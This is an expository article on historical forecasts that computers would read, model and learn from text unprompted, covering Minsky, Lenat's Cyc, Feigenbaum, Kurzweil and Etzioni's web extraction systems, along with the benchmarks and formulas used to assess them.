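# Forecasts that machines would read and learn on their own, and how benchmarks have tested them

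## What it means for a machine to read on its own

Machine reading is the automatic understanding of text without human supervision. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, and his colleagues defined the term this way in 2006. Since at least 1970, researchers and futurists have predicted that computers would read ordinary prose, build a model of what it describes, and then gather knowledge without anyone telling them what to learn.

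Machines that read on their own are attractive partly for practical reasons. In the book chapter *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can’t Read?* (2019), the cognitive scientist Marcus and the computer scientist Davis write that medical research produces seven thousand papers a day, more than any doctor can follow. Etzioni also argues, in the lecture slides *Open Information Extraction at Web Scale*, that artificial intelligence needs a massive stock of knowledge. He considers hand-built databases, games and volunteers as sources, and concludes that the knowledge must be acquired automatically.

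### The lost wallet

Marcus and Davis use a scene from *Farmer Boy*, a children's book by Laura Ingalls Wilder. Nine-year-old Almanzo finds a wallet full of money in the street. His father guesses that it belongs to a Mr. Thompson. Almanzo finds Mr. Thompson in a shop and asks whether he has lost a pocketbook, an old word for a wallet. Mr. Thompson jumps, slaps a hand to his pocket and shouts that he has lost one with fifteen hundred dollars in it. "Is this it?" Almanzo asks. Mr. Thompson snatches the wallet, counts the bills twice, sighs with relief and remarks that the boy hasn't stolen any.

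The chapter has five questions about the scene. People find them easy, yet Wilder answers hardly any of them outright, so readers have to draw on what they already know to answer each one.

- Why did Mr. Thompson slap his pocket? People tend to carry wallets in their pockets, a hand on the outside of a pocket can feel whether anything is inside, and someone who suddenly doubts a thing that matters to him will usually check it at once.
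- Did he know, before Almanzo spoke, that the wallet was missing? People can drop things without noticing. The jump and the slap make sense only if the question came as news.
- What does Almanzo mean by "Is this it?" The word "this" refers to the wallet in the boy's hand, and "it" to the wallet that Mr. Thompson has lost. Whether they are one and the same wallet is what Almanzo wants to find out.
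- Who almost lost $1,500? Money goes missing along with the wallet that holds it, and getting the wallet back turns a loss into a near miss.
- Was all the money still there? A man counts his cash to see whether any has gone, and he doesn't sigh with relief on finding it short.

Marcus and Davis supply most of this knowledge. For the last two questions, they say only that the reasoning is just as rich, so the knowledge given there is a reconstruction.

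On 16 November 2018, Marcus and Davis also entered the story into the leading model on the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence's website, with four easier questions. The model correctly answered how much money there was and who owned it, but got the other two questions wrong. Asked what was in the pocketbook, it answered "counted the money", and asked who found it, it answered Mr. Thompson. Marcus and Davis thought at the time that robust machine reading was still fairly distant. Their test covered one system in 2018, and its result can't be applied to later systems.

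### Reading, modelling and unprompted acquisition

The old forecast runs together three abilities that can come apart. Reading, in the narrow sense, is answering questions about a text. Modelling is representing the situation that the text describes: who is there, what they have and know, and how that changes. Unprompted acquisition is gathering lasting knowledge on the system's own initiative, so that the system and not a person chooses what to read and what to keep. (A "prompt" here is any human request.)

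According to Marcus and Davis, a reader models the wallet scene by picking out three characters, filling in facts about them (Almanzo is a boy, his father an adult), and then adding the events and the relations among them. Psychologists call the result a cognitive model or a situation model. Its smallest unit may be what Daniel Kahneman and Anne Treisman named an object file, a record of one object and its properties. In Marcus and Davis's account, the reader builds the model first and then uses it to answer questions, translate the story, or parody it.

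One way to test whether a reader has a model of the story is to ask what would have happened if the situation had been different. If Almanzo had said that he had found his own grandmother's wallet, Mr. Thompson would have had no reason to jump. If a mugger had taken the wallet at knifepoint, Mr. Thompson would already have known about it. A reader could also be asked what would have happened if Mr. Thompson had slapped his pocket and felt the bulge he expected. Wilder's text doesn't contain the answer, so the reader has to work out what would follow from the change. A program that matches the words of a question to the words of a passage may be able to answer "How much money was in the pocketbook?" but have no text to match for this question. Still, a system could in principle answer any finite list of such questions without a model, so how many right answers it takes to establish that it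 has one is open to dispute.

A system could read a story, and perhaps model it, well enough to get the five questions and the bulge right without learning anything from it. If someone closes the program and asks the next morning who found the wallet, the system may have no answer, because it kept nothing about the scene after the session ended. It would have kept something if the user had told it to save the story, but only because a person instructed it to. A child who picks up *Farmer Boy* on her own may remember for decades, without being asked to, that "pocketbook" once meant a wallet.

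Researchers writing about autonomy have often meant something weaker than unprompted acquisition. In *Machine Reading at the University of Washington*, Poon, Christensen and colleagues wanted a system to go from raw text to answers, with high accuracy, at the scale of the web, with minimal human effort, and with continuous learning from new documents and from its users. The last two requirements come nearest to unprompted acquisition, but a system could meet both while a person picked every document it read. A closer description appears in Chiarcos's lecture slides, *Semantische Technologien (M-TANI)* (2013), which quote an unnamed author calling machine reading an "exploratory, open-ended, serendipitous process".

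### From a corpus to new beliefs

Etzioni's definition has a compact form, which the lecture slides *Machine Reading & Open Information Extraction* (2011) reproduce:

R(C) + B → B′

C is a corpus, or collection of texts, and R is the operation of reading it. B is the set of beliefs the system holds before reading, and B′ is the set it holds afterwards. In the wallet scene, C is a page of Wilder, B includes the belief that people usually carry wallets in their pockets, and B′ includes the belief that Mr. Thompson hadn't noticed his loss. B′ can include beliefs that the text doesn't state. In an example from Poon and colleagues, a system finds "kale contains calcium" in one place and "calcium helps prevent osteoporosis" in another, and infers that kale helps prevent osteoporosis.

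Two features of the formula matter for judging the forecasts. The background beliefs B are on the left side, so a system that knew nothing about wallets or pockets would infer little from the scene, however well it parsed the sentences. The formula also has no term for who selects C, so a system could satisfy it even if people chose everything it read.

The formula also includes the word "beliefs", and beliefs may be false. Etzioni distinguishes two kinds of error. A program that reads "Al Gore invented the Internet" and stores invented(Al Gore, Internet) has read the sentence correctly but acquired a false belief. A program that reads a sentence about the rising cost of the war against Iraq and stores above(Iraq, 500 billion dollars) has misread it, and more careful reading can correct only this second kind of error.

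### One text, or a great many

Micro-reading means getting everything out of one text, while macro-reading means getting facts out of a large collection in which many documents repeat them. *Populating the Semantic Web by Macro-Reading Internet Text* (Mitchell, 2009) describes reading a single document as very difficult and reading hundreds of millions at once as much easier, because the system can combine evidence across documents. Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University later built NELL, a program that gathered facts from the web for years.

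Repetition helps for a simple statistical reason. Suppose a program looks for cities with the phrase "cities such as", and a name that follows the phrase really is a city with probability p. If the name turns up in k different sentences, and errors in those sentences are independent, then the probability that it is a city is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.9, one sighting gives a probability of 0.9 and two give 0.99. *Machine Reading & Open Information Extraction* gives an example of ten sentences in which New York and Tokyo each appear twice, while Paris, Kabul and Africa each appear once, so the formula gives Africa a 0.9 probability of being a city. The formula also ignores how many sentences the program has read. Two sightings in 50,000 sentences score the same 0.99 as two in ten, although a mistake has many more chances to recur in 50,000. Mistakes do recur. The slides give 286 search hits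 for "Canada and other cities", against 980 for "Atlanta and other cities". Checking a second phrase helps a good deal here, since "cities such as Canada" has 7 hits and "cities such as Atlanta" has 5,860.

None of this helps much with the wallet, because Mr. Thompson slaps his pocket once, in one book, and a system has to work out why from that page. In *Empirical Studies in Learning to Read*, Freedman, Loper and colleagues (2010) made a similar case for micro-reading, pointing to people and things that documents rarely mention. They also noted that the two kinds of reading need different tests. In one evaluation programme, human annotators marked every relevant fact in about 25,000 words, and a system had to find each mention. In another, a system succeeded if it found a fact anywhere in a collection of 1.3 million documents. A system can score well on the second kind of test and still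 miss most of what any given page contains.

Another weakness of macro-reading is that writers leave out what everyone knows. Marcus and Davis remark that Wilder's story would be dull if she had to explain that people keep wallets in their pockets. The background beliefs B that a reader needs most may therefore be the ones that appear least often in documents.

### Terms for systems and tests

A knowledge base is a store of facts in a fixed form that a program can query. A common form is the triple, which joins two things by a relation, as in servedWith(tea, biscuits). TextRunner, a program from Etzioni's group, turns "EBay was originally founded by Pierre Omidyar" into (Ebay, Founded by, Pierre Omidyar). Knowledge bases differ in how many relations they allow. Etzioni counts 92 in one called Yago, about 500 in NELL, and over 1.5 million in the output of ReVerb, which takes its relations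 from the verbs in the text instead of a predefined list. A triple can easily express "Mr. Thompson owns the wallet", but it is an awkward form for "Mr. Thompson didn't know until Almanzo asked". A program that stores a fact may also be unable to reason with it. Marcus and Davis found that WolframAlpha, a question-answering service with large built-in databases, could supply Ella Fitzgerald's dates of birth and death but wrongly answered "No" when they asked whether she was alive in 1960.

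Precision is the share of the facts a system extracts that are correct, and recall is the share of the facts in the texts that it manages to extract. Freedman and colleagues had a program learn to recognise 11 relations from a handful of examples each. Without human help, it reached a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.37, so about two-thirds of what it extracted was correct, but it missed well over half of what was there. The two figures trade off, because a program that returns only its safest guess will have high precision but almost no recall. Recall is much harder to measure, because someone has to know everything the texts contain, which nobody does for a collection the size of the web.

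A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Engineers train it by running it over a vast collection of text and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the words that actually come next become more probable. In symbols, they reduce the sum of −log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁), where wₜ is the word at position t. Later rounds of training usually add human ratings and tasks with checkable answers. Parametric knowledge is what the trained model can state from its weights alone, without being given a text that contains the answer. A model may well know about Almanzo in this way if *Farmer Boy*, or writing about it, was in the collection. Such knowledge lasts, but people generally decide what the model trains on and when, and answering questions does not ordinarily change the weights.

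The context window is the amount of text a language model can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The wallet scene needs a few hundred tokens, and a very long novel needs several hundred thousand. The model can draw on anything in the window while it composes an answer, but that text is gone when the session ends unless other software has saved it. Some products save notes from one session and load them into the next. When such a system is said to "remember", either the system or its designers may have decided what to save.

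Retrieval is finding the documents or passages in a collection that are relevant to a question. The oldest method, in use since the early 1960s, matches words in the query to words in the document. A newer one turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the vectors closest to the question's. Google's Talk to Books did this in 2018 with the sentences of 100,000 books, returning twenty for each question. When Marcus and Davis asked it who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver, six of the twenty answers identified Judas. When they changed the wording to "30 coins", only a tenth of the answers did, and when they also changed "betrayed" to "sold out", none did. Many current systems retrieve passages and place them in a language model's context window. These systems can fail because the search misses the right passage or because the model misreads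 it.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The five wallet questions with an answer key would make a very small one. A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same benchmark under stated conditions. Ten-year-olds with the page open would produce quite a different baseline from adults who read it last week. Benchmarks go wrong in a few well-known ways. A shortcut is a pattern that lets a system answer correctly without the ability being tested, for instance if the right answer is always the last person the passage names. Contamination occurs when the system's training data or search results contain the test items, or text that gives away their answers. Saturation occurs when the best systems all score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them.

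Most of the available evidence bears on reading, and much less of it on what a system does when nobody has asked it anything.

| Kind of evidence | Reading | Modelling | Unprompted acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running systems that gather facts | Yes, by the accuracy of the facts | Little, since triples hold few changes over time | In part: the facts last, but people usually set the goals |
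| Question-answering tests | Yes | Only where the wording alone won't yield the answer | No |
| Controlled experiments that alter the text or the question | Yes | Yes, more directly than other evidence | No |
| Book-length and search benchmarks | Yes | In part, where answers depend on events far apart | No: a system may choose its sources, but a person sets the question |
| Training experiments | In part, by questions after the text is gone | In part, if the questions call for inference | Keeping, yes; choosing, seldom |
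| Studies of systems in use | Yes, on documents that people care about | Seldom | Only if the system acts without a request |
| Wagers and gradings of forecasts | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms |

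## The forecasts from 1970 to 2006 and the reasons given for them

The American weekly Life (1970) published *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a profile of a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, in its issue of 20 November. The journalist also interviewed Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Darrach (1970), Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, or between late 1973 and late 1978. It would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". It would then start to educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have powers beyond calculation a few months later.

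Darrach asked other researchers about the prediction. Many of them thought the timetable wishful, and a common reply was "give us 15 years", which would have meant 1985. He writes that all of them agreed such a machine would come. Minsky later disputed the quotation, and its wording comes from Darrach's account of a conversation. Darrach could be careless (he gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald), so it seems unwise to treat three to eight years as Minsky's considered estimate. The 15-year figure may better reflect what people in the field believed, though it also comes from Darrach.

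In the quotation, Minsky predicts that the machine will reach human level and then teach itself, but he doesn't explain how it would do either. Darrach describes one way this might happen. At Stanford, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum had found it slow to write a new program for each chemistry problem, so they wanted to teach their computer how they wrote the programs so that it could program itself. Lederberg thought this would work in any field. Darrach is more cautious about reading. Shaky understood some 100 words of written English, and no program could yet browse through a book and grow as it went. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year attempt to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert said it took a page of instructions to convey that "Mary had a little lamb" doesn't mean she ate it for lunch.

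One line of a rhyme took a page of instructions. If readers bring that much knowledge to every sentence, someone or something has to put it into the machine. The later forecasts differ mainly over who or what would do this work.

### Lenat's crossover

Douglas Lenat thought people would have to type in the knowledge machines needed. He had spent 1975 to 1984 on two programs, AM and Eurisko, that made discoveries by themselves for a while. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) argues that such programs stop before becoming generally intelligent because most learning happens at the fringe of what the learner already knows. A program that knows little has a short fringe and learns slowly, and he thought that even Eurisko knew only a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows.

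*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), an earlier account of the project, explains learning at the fringe using Minsky's observation that people seldom learn "what" and usually learn "which". They find something familiar that resembles the new thing, then record the exceptions. A child who asks whether a Volkswagen will grow up to be a big car is learning this way, but has chosen a misleading resemblance. Programmers already worked similarly. To add a rule to a program, they often copied the most similar existing rule and edited it, which saved time and kept the new rule consistent with the old ones. A programmer with only a couple of hundred rules to copy from may find none close enough, but the chance of a good match improves as the collection grows.

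Lenat and colleagues wanted the program to find the match itself and then do much of the editing. Suppose it has an analogy between treating a disease and fighting a war, with bacteria as enemy soldiers and drugs as weapons. If it has a rule about sending infiltrators to undermine the enemy from within but finds no medical counterpart, it could suggest creating one and make most of the substitutions. The program would then be detecting a gap in its own knowledge, which comes closer to unprompted acquisition than anything in the Minsky quotation, although it needs an analogy to expose the gap. Lenat and colleagues argue that most analogies work because a common cause made the two things alike, and that the same cause has often produced further likenesses that nobody has noticed yet. That is a reason to try the new rule, but it doesn't guarantee that the rule is correct, so somebody would still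 have to check whether medicine has anything that works like an infiltrator.

Machines also lack the knowledge they need to read. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, compares "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" with the same sentence ending "because they advocated violence". The word "they" means the police in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. Lenat argues that statistics about which words occur together won't settle such cases, while a few facts about police and demonstrators make them trivial. A machine therefore needs knowledge to read, but reading is the obvious way to get knowledge in bulk. Texts also leave out the knowledge the machine most needs, which even a children's encyclopedia is unlikely to print. Lenat's examples include that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter while half a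 table isn't a table.

Lenat saw two ways out of the circle. One was to work out everything that evolution has built into a newborn, put it into a machine with a suitable body, and raise the machine for years, letting it bump into walls and sending it to kindergarten. The other, which he called priming the pump, was for people to write down in one knowledge base the tens of millions of facts, stories and rules of thumb that a newspaper writer assumes every reader has. He and Mary Shepherd had been doing this since late 1984 on a project called Cyc at MCC, a research company in Austin, Texas.

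In 1989 Cyc held about half a million entries. Lenat expected that number to grow tenfold by mid-1990, to about 5 million, and tenfold again by the end of 1994, to about 50 million. At roughly that point he expected "a kind of crossover", after which it would be cheaper to let the system enlarge itself, learning mostly on its own and from online texts. He wrote that once the base was large enough, people could still educate the system in the usual ways, with a carefully graded series of readings, thought-provoking questions, and a good metaphor wherever it got stuck.

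Crossover is a claim about the effort needed to add facts, which Lenat doesn't write out as a formula. Let h(n) be the effort of adding one sound fact by hand when the base already holds n facts, and let r(n) be the effort of having the system acquire one by reading, including the effort of catching its mistakes. For small n, r(n) is far above h(n). The forecast is that r(n) falls below h(n) near n = 50 million.

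Most of the evidence in the essay concerns h. Lenat had worried that his staff would use one term in slightly different senses or enter the same fact twice under different names. He also insisted on building everything from simpler parts, so nobody could enter LaysEggsInWater before the base contained eggs and water. This made facts hard to enter while the base was small. As it grew, the set of basic terms stabilized and each new fact took less work to enter. This helped the project, but a falling h by itself postpones the crossover, because reading then has to improve on an easier method. Lenat gives no measurement of r. The choice of 50 million therefore looks like a guess about how much everybody knows, combined with the hope that this amount would be enough.

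The plan also required adding entries much faster. The first half million had taken about five years, or 100,000 a year. To reach 5 million by mid-1990, the project had to add some 4.5 million more in about a year. It then had to add 10 million a year until the end of 1994, a hundred times the early average. Lenat counted on Cyc to help by guessing at new entries, detecting conflicts and finding gaps. In effect, the plan depended on much automation well before the date when automation was to take over.

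He ended by giving September 1, 1994 as a tongue-in-cheek answer to the question in his title. The project had started in September 1984, and the crossover "was and still is scheduled" for ten years later. The exact day was a joke, but he seems to have meant the year, since he also fully expected Cyc to bring about a renaissance in machine learning and looked forward to returning to the field's good graces in the second half of the 1990s.

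In November 1995, fourteen months after the forecast date, Lenat described the project as still "moving toward the transition point". He now recalled the original plan as a million hand-written axioms, enough for a critical mass, with learning from text to begin in the mid-1990s. About a million axioms were in place, so the project had reached the critical mass as he now described it, but the crossover hadn't come. He also wrote that he and Shepherd had begun "knowing we had little chance of success", though there is little sign of that doubt in the 1989 schedule.

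It would be unfair to judge Lenat by the number of entries alone, because a knowledge base can shrink as it becomes better organised. He points out that Cyc held a general rule that any two professions are probably independent unless one is a kind of the other. With that rule and a thousand statements such as "Surgeons are doctors", his staff did not have to enter another million such as "Surgeons are rarely masons". It is fair to judge him on the crossover, because he said what would happen and when.

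### Textbooks as an education

In 1988 Raj Reddy, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a much smaller task, in which a machine would read a textbook chapter and answer the questions at the end. Answering them often takes more than the chapter states, so the task could test some modelling as well as reading. The machine would not be acquiring knowledge unprompted, since a person gives it the chapter and someone else has written the questions. This was more a challenge than a forecast, and the wording that Feigenbaum later repeated has no deadline. One merit of the task is that anyone can picture a machine failing it, and researchers eventually gave computers school exams.

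Feigenbaum built a larger plan around it. By then he was known for expert systems, programs that rival specialists in one narrow field, and in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 2003) he counted tens of thousands of them. He had learned from them that knowledge matters far more than clever reasoning. In a medical emergency, he wrote, he would want his colleagues to rush him to Stanford's medical school rather than its mathematics department, although the mathematicians were some of the most powerful reasoners in the world. He agreed with Lenat that acquiring knowledge was the bottleneck. He also thought that machine learning, which had moved towards statistics, had done essentially nothing to relieve it, and that Cyc's staff were still encoding concepts one at a time.

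Feigenbaum's remedy was to have people type in less and software start reading sooner. People would first encode a beginner's understanding of one subject, such as molecular biology, from a respected introductory text. Software would then read the next book in the field and add to the knowledge base as it went. The program could ask about language it couldn't handle, and a person could correct a misunderstanding or add a concept it had missed, but human intervention could account for no more than 10% of the structures in the knowledge base. He estimated that this would speed up the building of large knowledge bases about tenfold. It isn't quite clear whether the beginner's base counts towards the 10%, which could decide whether the program passes if it reads only one or two further books.

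Feigenbaum proposed a final test of the machine's learning, which he named the Feigenbaum Test. It adapts Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a judge has to tell a computer from a person by their answers. The human player is a member of the US National Academy in one of three chosen fields. The judge, another member, can't see which player is which, and poses problems and asks for explanations and theories. The computer succeeds if the judge can't reliably pick out the human in one of the three fields. Intermediate goals would be performance at the level of a college major, a master's degree or a doctorate.

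Oddly, the test needn't involve much reading. Feigenbaum suggests that the players might talk in the stylised jargon of their field, to keep ordinary language understanding out of the test. A system could pass even if its staff had typed in every fact. Only the 10% limit ties the result to learning from text, so both conditions are needed.

Feigenbaum's next step comes closest to the old idea of a machine that educates itself. After passing the test, the system would keep reading new literature in its field, with less help than before, and would retake the test every two years. To succeed, it would have to pass once in four years. Feigenbaum describes this phase as something like a collaboration, in which people and the machine learn the new material together. He set no date for any of this. His only long-range guess was that, if researchers seriously attacked the problems, the journal's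 100th-anniversary issue could publish results from an ultra-intelligent computer. He was writing in its fiftieth volume, so that points to the early 2050s, much later than any forecast Darrach had heard in 1970.

### Growth in computing power

Ray Kurzweil was an inventor whose companies had made reading machines for blind people and speech-recognition software. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he expected that by the 2010s computers would read on their own and model what they read, and that by 2029 machines would be learning without people supplying the knowledge. He is the only one of these forecasters who gave dates for reading, modelling and independent learning.

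Kurzweil based his dates on a curve of growth in computing power. He argued that progress speeds up because each technology helps to build the next, and that when one way of making chips reaches its limit, another replaces it. In his chapters on future years, it takes a supercomputer to match the capacity of one human brain in 2009. By 2019 about $4,000 buys that capacity, and by 2029 $1,000 buys the capacity of a thousand brains. Computing power per dollar would therefore have to grow 4,000-fold from 2019 to 2029, doubling about every ten months.

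Kurzweil thought that, besides speed, a machine would need knowledge and learning methods such as neural networks. He considered hand-coded knowledge tedious to produce and brittle in use, but he also thought that acquiring knowledge through language was extremely complex. The curve predicts only when the hardware will be ready, and the forecast depends on methods for reading being ready at about the same time.

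A figure in Darrach's article gives an early reason to doubt that assumption. Darrach mentions a planned computer that would store more than a trillion bits, one estimate of the brain's capacity. A trillion bits is 125 gigabytes, and by the mid-2000s an ordinary home computer could hold that much without being able to follow *Farmer Boy*. Kurzweil could fairly reply that he was counting processing speed as well as storage. Unlike Lenat's approach, his would also not require anyone to write a million axioms, provided a general learning method could turn extra computing power into knowledge. In 1999 it was unknown whether any method could do that with ordinary text.

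The philosopher John Searle raised a different objection. He imagined a man in a room who manipulates symbols by following rules. His work wins chess games outside the room, but he doesn't know he is playing chess. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position. Kurzweil replied that no single neuron understands the problem a brain is working on, either. A reading test can't settle their disagreement, because Searle could accept that a machine got every answer right and still deny that it understood anything. Such a test can provide evidence on the narrower question of modelling.

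### The web as a source

By the early 2000s the web held more text than any staff could encode, which led to two different plans. Feigenbaum's relied on the Semantic Web, an international effort to have the owners of web pages label their contents in a form that programs could use. Programs he called "semantics scrapers" would gather the labels and merge them into one huge knowledge base, and editors would check the result. People would still encode the knowledge by hand, as in Lenat's project, but there would be hundreds of thousands of them, perhaps millions, each describing their own pages. Feigenbaum called the plan a vision rather than a "challenge" because he had no test for when it had succeeded, but he expected to know within a decade, by about 2013, whether it would work.

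Etzioni's group, which began its KnowItAll project in 2003, wanted programs to use the sentences that people had already written. *KnowItAll* (Etzioni, Soderland and colleagues, 2005) lists among the project's aims extracting information in any subject and any genre, without supervision, at massive scale and with high precision. The program queried Google both to find candidate facts and to check them, and it combined what it found across documents. It used the same statistical idea as the "cities such as" example.

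Repetition offers a way around Lenat's circle. A program that can't tell who "they" are in the sentence about the demonstrators can skip that sentence, because another page may state the same fact more plainly. The program only needs to be able to read easy sentences, and to have enough of them that its correct readings outnumber its mistakes. Lenat would probably have answered that repetition can't teach a program that you have to be awake to eat, because nobody writes that down.

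In 2006 Etzioni and two colleagues, Michele Banko and Michael Cafarella, urged the AI field to pursue machine reading and said the time was ripe, but they set no deadline. Some of the components already worked. *Machine Reading & Open Information Extraction* lists information extraction, text mining and textual entailment (judging whether one statement follows from another) among the components. No system yet combined them and drew conclusions from what it had read. In his later lectures Etzioni summarizes the process as text, then assertions, then inferences.

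### Which of them could fail

| Forecaster and year | What was to happen | Deadline | Part of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky, as quoted by Darrach, 1970 | A machine of average human intelligence reads Shakespeare, then educates itself | 1973 to 1978 | Reading, then unprompted acquisition |
| Reddy, 1988 | A machine reads a textbook chapter and answers the questions at the end | None | Reading, some modelling |
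| Lenat, 1989 | Learning mostly from online text becomes cheaper than entering facts by hand | End of 1994 | Reading, and keeping what is read |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Computers read and model text, and later learn without human help | The 2010s, then 2029 | All three |
| Feigenbaum, 2003 | A machine builds an expert's knowledge from textbooks with at most 10% human intervention, then keeps up with its field | None | Reading, and keeping what is read |
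| Feigenbaum, 2003 | Programs distil a huge knowledge base from labelled web pages | About 2013 | Gathering knowledge, with little reading of prose |
| Etzioni, Banko and Cafarella, 2006 | Programs understand text without supervision | None | Reading, and inference from it |

The forecast attributed to Minsky was specific enough to test, and it was wrong. No machine in 1978 had average human intelligence, which is clear even without a precise definition of "office politics". Lenat's forecast was also testable, and its failure is more useful because he had given a reason that others could examine. If the crossover didn't come on time, then either 50 million facts was the wrong quantity, or his staff couldn't enter them fast enough, or a lack of that kind of knowledge wasn't what kept machines from reading. The missed date alone doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

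Feigenbaum gave the most exact conditions, with a judge, a pass mark and a limit on help, but his textbook challenge has no deadline, so it can never be overdue. His web vision has a date but no test. Scoring Reddy's task would require a few more decisions, such as which textbook to use, how many right answers to require, and whether the machine may have seen the book before. The 2006 proposal is a research programme, and its claim that the time was ripe could be wrong without this becoming clear on any particular day.

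Kurzweil gave firm dates for his forecasts but worded them vaguely. "Reading" and "modelling" could describe a program that answers simple questions about a news story or one that follows a long novel, so a generous judge and a strict one could disagree about the same system in 2019. Some of his other forecasts are even vaguer. He expected "prevalent reports" by 2019 of computers passing Turing's test, though without rigour. Someone would probably make such a report in any decade. He expected machines to pass routinely in 2029, which hasn't arrived yet. Later forecasters have tried to turn claims like these into bets with written terms.

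The forecasts are vaguest about machines acquiring knowledge unprompted. Minsky is quoted as saying that the machine will "educate itself", and Lenat that it will learn "mostly on its own". Only Feigenbaum proposed an examination, and it measures what the machine knows after four years of keeping up with its field. A machine could therefore pass even if a librarian had chosen every article it read.

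## Systems built to gather knowledge from text

People were still adding facts to Cyc by hand ten years after the date Lenat had set for the crossover. In 2005 it held about 3.2 million facts and rules, which its makers thought was enough to start using the web to find more. *Searching for Common Sense*, by Matuszek, Witbrock, Lenat and four colleagues, describes the attempt.

### Cyc searches the web

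The program started with a fact missing from Cyc, such as who founded the militant group Palestinian Islamic Jihad (PIJ). It generated search strings like "PIJ, founded by", sent them to Google, and looked in the matching sentences for a name of the right kind. It then checked each resulting candidate fact against what Cyc already held. This check could rule out the sculptor Auguste Rodin, for example, because he had died 72 years before the group began. If a candidate passed, the program wrote it as an English sentence, searched Google again, and dropped the candidate if no page contained the sentence. A person then reviewed the rest.

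In one run, the program made about 4,290 searches to answer 348 questions and found 1,016 candidate facts. Cyc already contained 384 of them and flagged only 4 as contradictory. The second search removed 566. That left 61 new facts for the reviewer, who judged 32 to be true and 29 false, a precision of 52%. The list of results gives 77 "novel, correct facts", but this appears to be a mistake, since 77 is also the number of facts the program sorted correctly (32 true ones it kept and 45 false ones it dropped).

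The reviewer also looked at 53 of the 566 dropped candidates and found that 8 were true. Matuszek and colleagues conclude from this that the second search kept 80% of the true facts, or 32 out of 40. But that total of 40 includes true facts from all the candidates that passed and from only a small sample of those that didn't. If the sample was typical, about 85 of the dropped candidates were true, and the search kept only a little over a quarter of the true facts.

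Cyc's existing knowledge helped, as Lenat had expected, by supplying the questions, the kinds of answer to look for and the 384 matches with known facts. It did much less to catch falsehoods, revealing only four contradictions among 1,016 candidates. Most of the filtering came from checking whether anyone on the web had written the same sentence.

Matuszek and colleagues also report that an untrained reviewer could approve facts found this way faster than trained staff could write them. Cyc had reached this point with about 3 million entries, rather than the 50 million Lenat had expected to need. The facts were ones you might look up in an almanac, such as the year the African National Congress began. People still had to supply common-sense knowledge, such as the fact that you have to be awake to eat. Matuszek and colleagues write that Cyc's original promise, a basis for learning from language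 as people do, "has not yet been fulfilled".

The program's makers partly determined its questions by picking 134 relations through trial and error, choosing ones that tended to produce useful searches. For each relation, the program generated questions about the things with the most entries in Cyc, on the assumption that these were the most interesting. The people with the most entries tended to be employees of Cycorp, the company that now ran the project.

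A later prototype, TextLearner, came closer to the kind of learning Lenat had described. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, paid for it to find out whether a program could acquire knowledge from text on its own (Curtis, Witbrock and colleagues, *The TextLearner System*). TextLearner read a document one sentence at a time. When a word was ambiguous, it kept the competing interpretations and could use a later sentence to choose between them.

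Curtis, Baxter and colleagues describe in *Methods of Rule Acquisition in the TextLearner System* how the program also acquired rules for reading. Cyc's dictionary had a meaning for "beer" as a substance but none for the countable noun, as in "two beers". TextLearner searched Cyc for related concepts and found one for a serving of beer. It then generated the hypothesis that the same relation could supply countable meanings for other foods and drinks, such as soda and pizza. From the phrase "Bantu word" in Wikipedia's article on Angola, it formed a general rule that the name of a language followed by a kind of word means a word of that kind in that language. It could use the new dictionary entries immediately, and trained staff reviewed the rules behind them later.

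Lenat had predicted this kind of learning, at the fringe of what a system already knows, and the beer rule would help with texts that the program hadn't yet seen. But a few good examples don't show how often such guesses were right. By the late 2000s, when Curtis and colleagues were writing, Cyc had just over 5 million entries, which Lenat had expected it to reach by mid-1990. The crossover never came, although he worked on the project until his death in 2023.

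### KnowItAll and TextRunner

Etzioni's group relied much less on prior knowledge. To find cities, a person gave KnowItAll the word "city", and the program inserted it into general patterns such as "cities such as". It sent the resulting phrases to a search engine, downloaded the pages, and collected the proper names that followed. It then checked each name by counting search hits. For a name x and a test phrase d, the score was

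hits(x together with d) / hits(x)

Dividing by hits(x) corrects for very common names, which turn up next to almost any phrase now and then. KnowItAll combined the scores from several test phrases into a probability. It used examples it had found itself to learn how much weight to give each phrase, so nobody had to label cities by hand.

KnowItAll still needed someone to name the category or relation, and it made many searches for each one. TextRunner, which followed in 2007, did not need a list of relations. It first ran a full grammatical parser over a small set of sentences and used rules to label which pairs of noun phrases had a trustworthy relation. It then used these labels to train a simpler and much faster classifier that needed only the words and their parts of speech.

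Given the sentence "EBay was originally founded by Pierre Omidyar", TextRunner tagged each word as a noun, verb and so on, and marked "EBay" and "Pierre Omidyar" as noun phrases. It took the words between them as the candidate relation and dropped "originally" as inessential. The classifier then accepted or rejected the triple. After going through all its pages, TextRunner merged identical triples and counted how many different sentences each had come from.

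To turn such a count into a confidence, the group replaced the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, which ignores how much the program has read. Their new model treats each sentence as a draw from an urn of names. Suppose that the urn holds C different cities and E different errors, that any one city has a probability c of coming up in a draw, and that any one error has a probability e. If a name has come up k times in n draws, the probability that it is a city is approximately

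1 / (1 + (E/C) × (e/c)^k × exp(n(c − e)))

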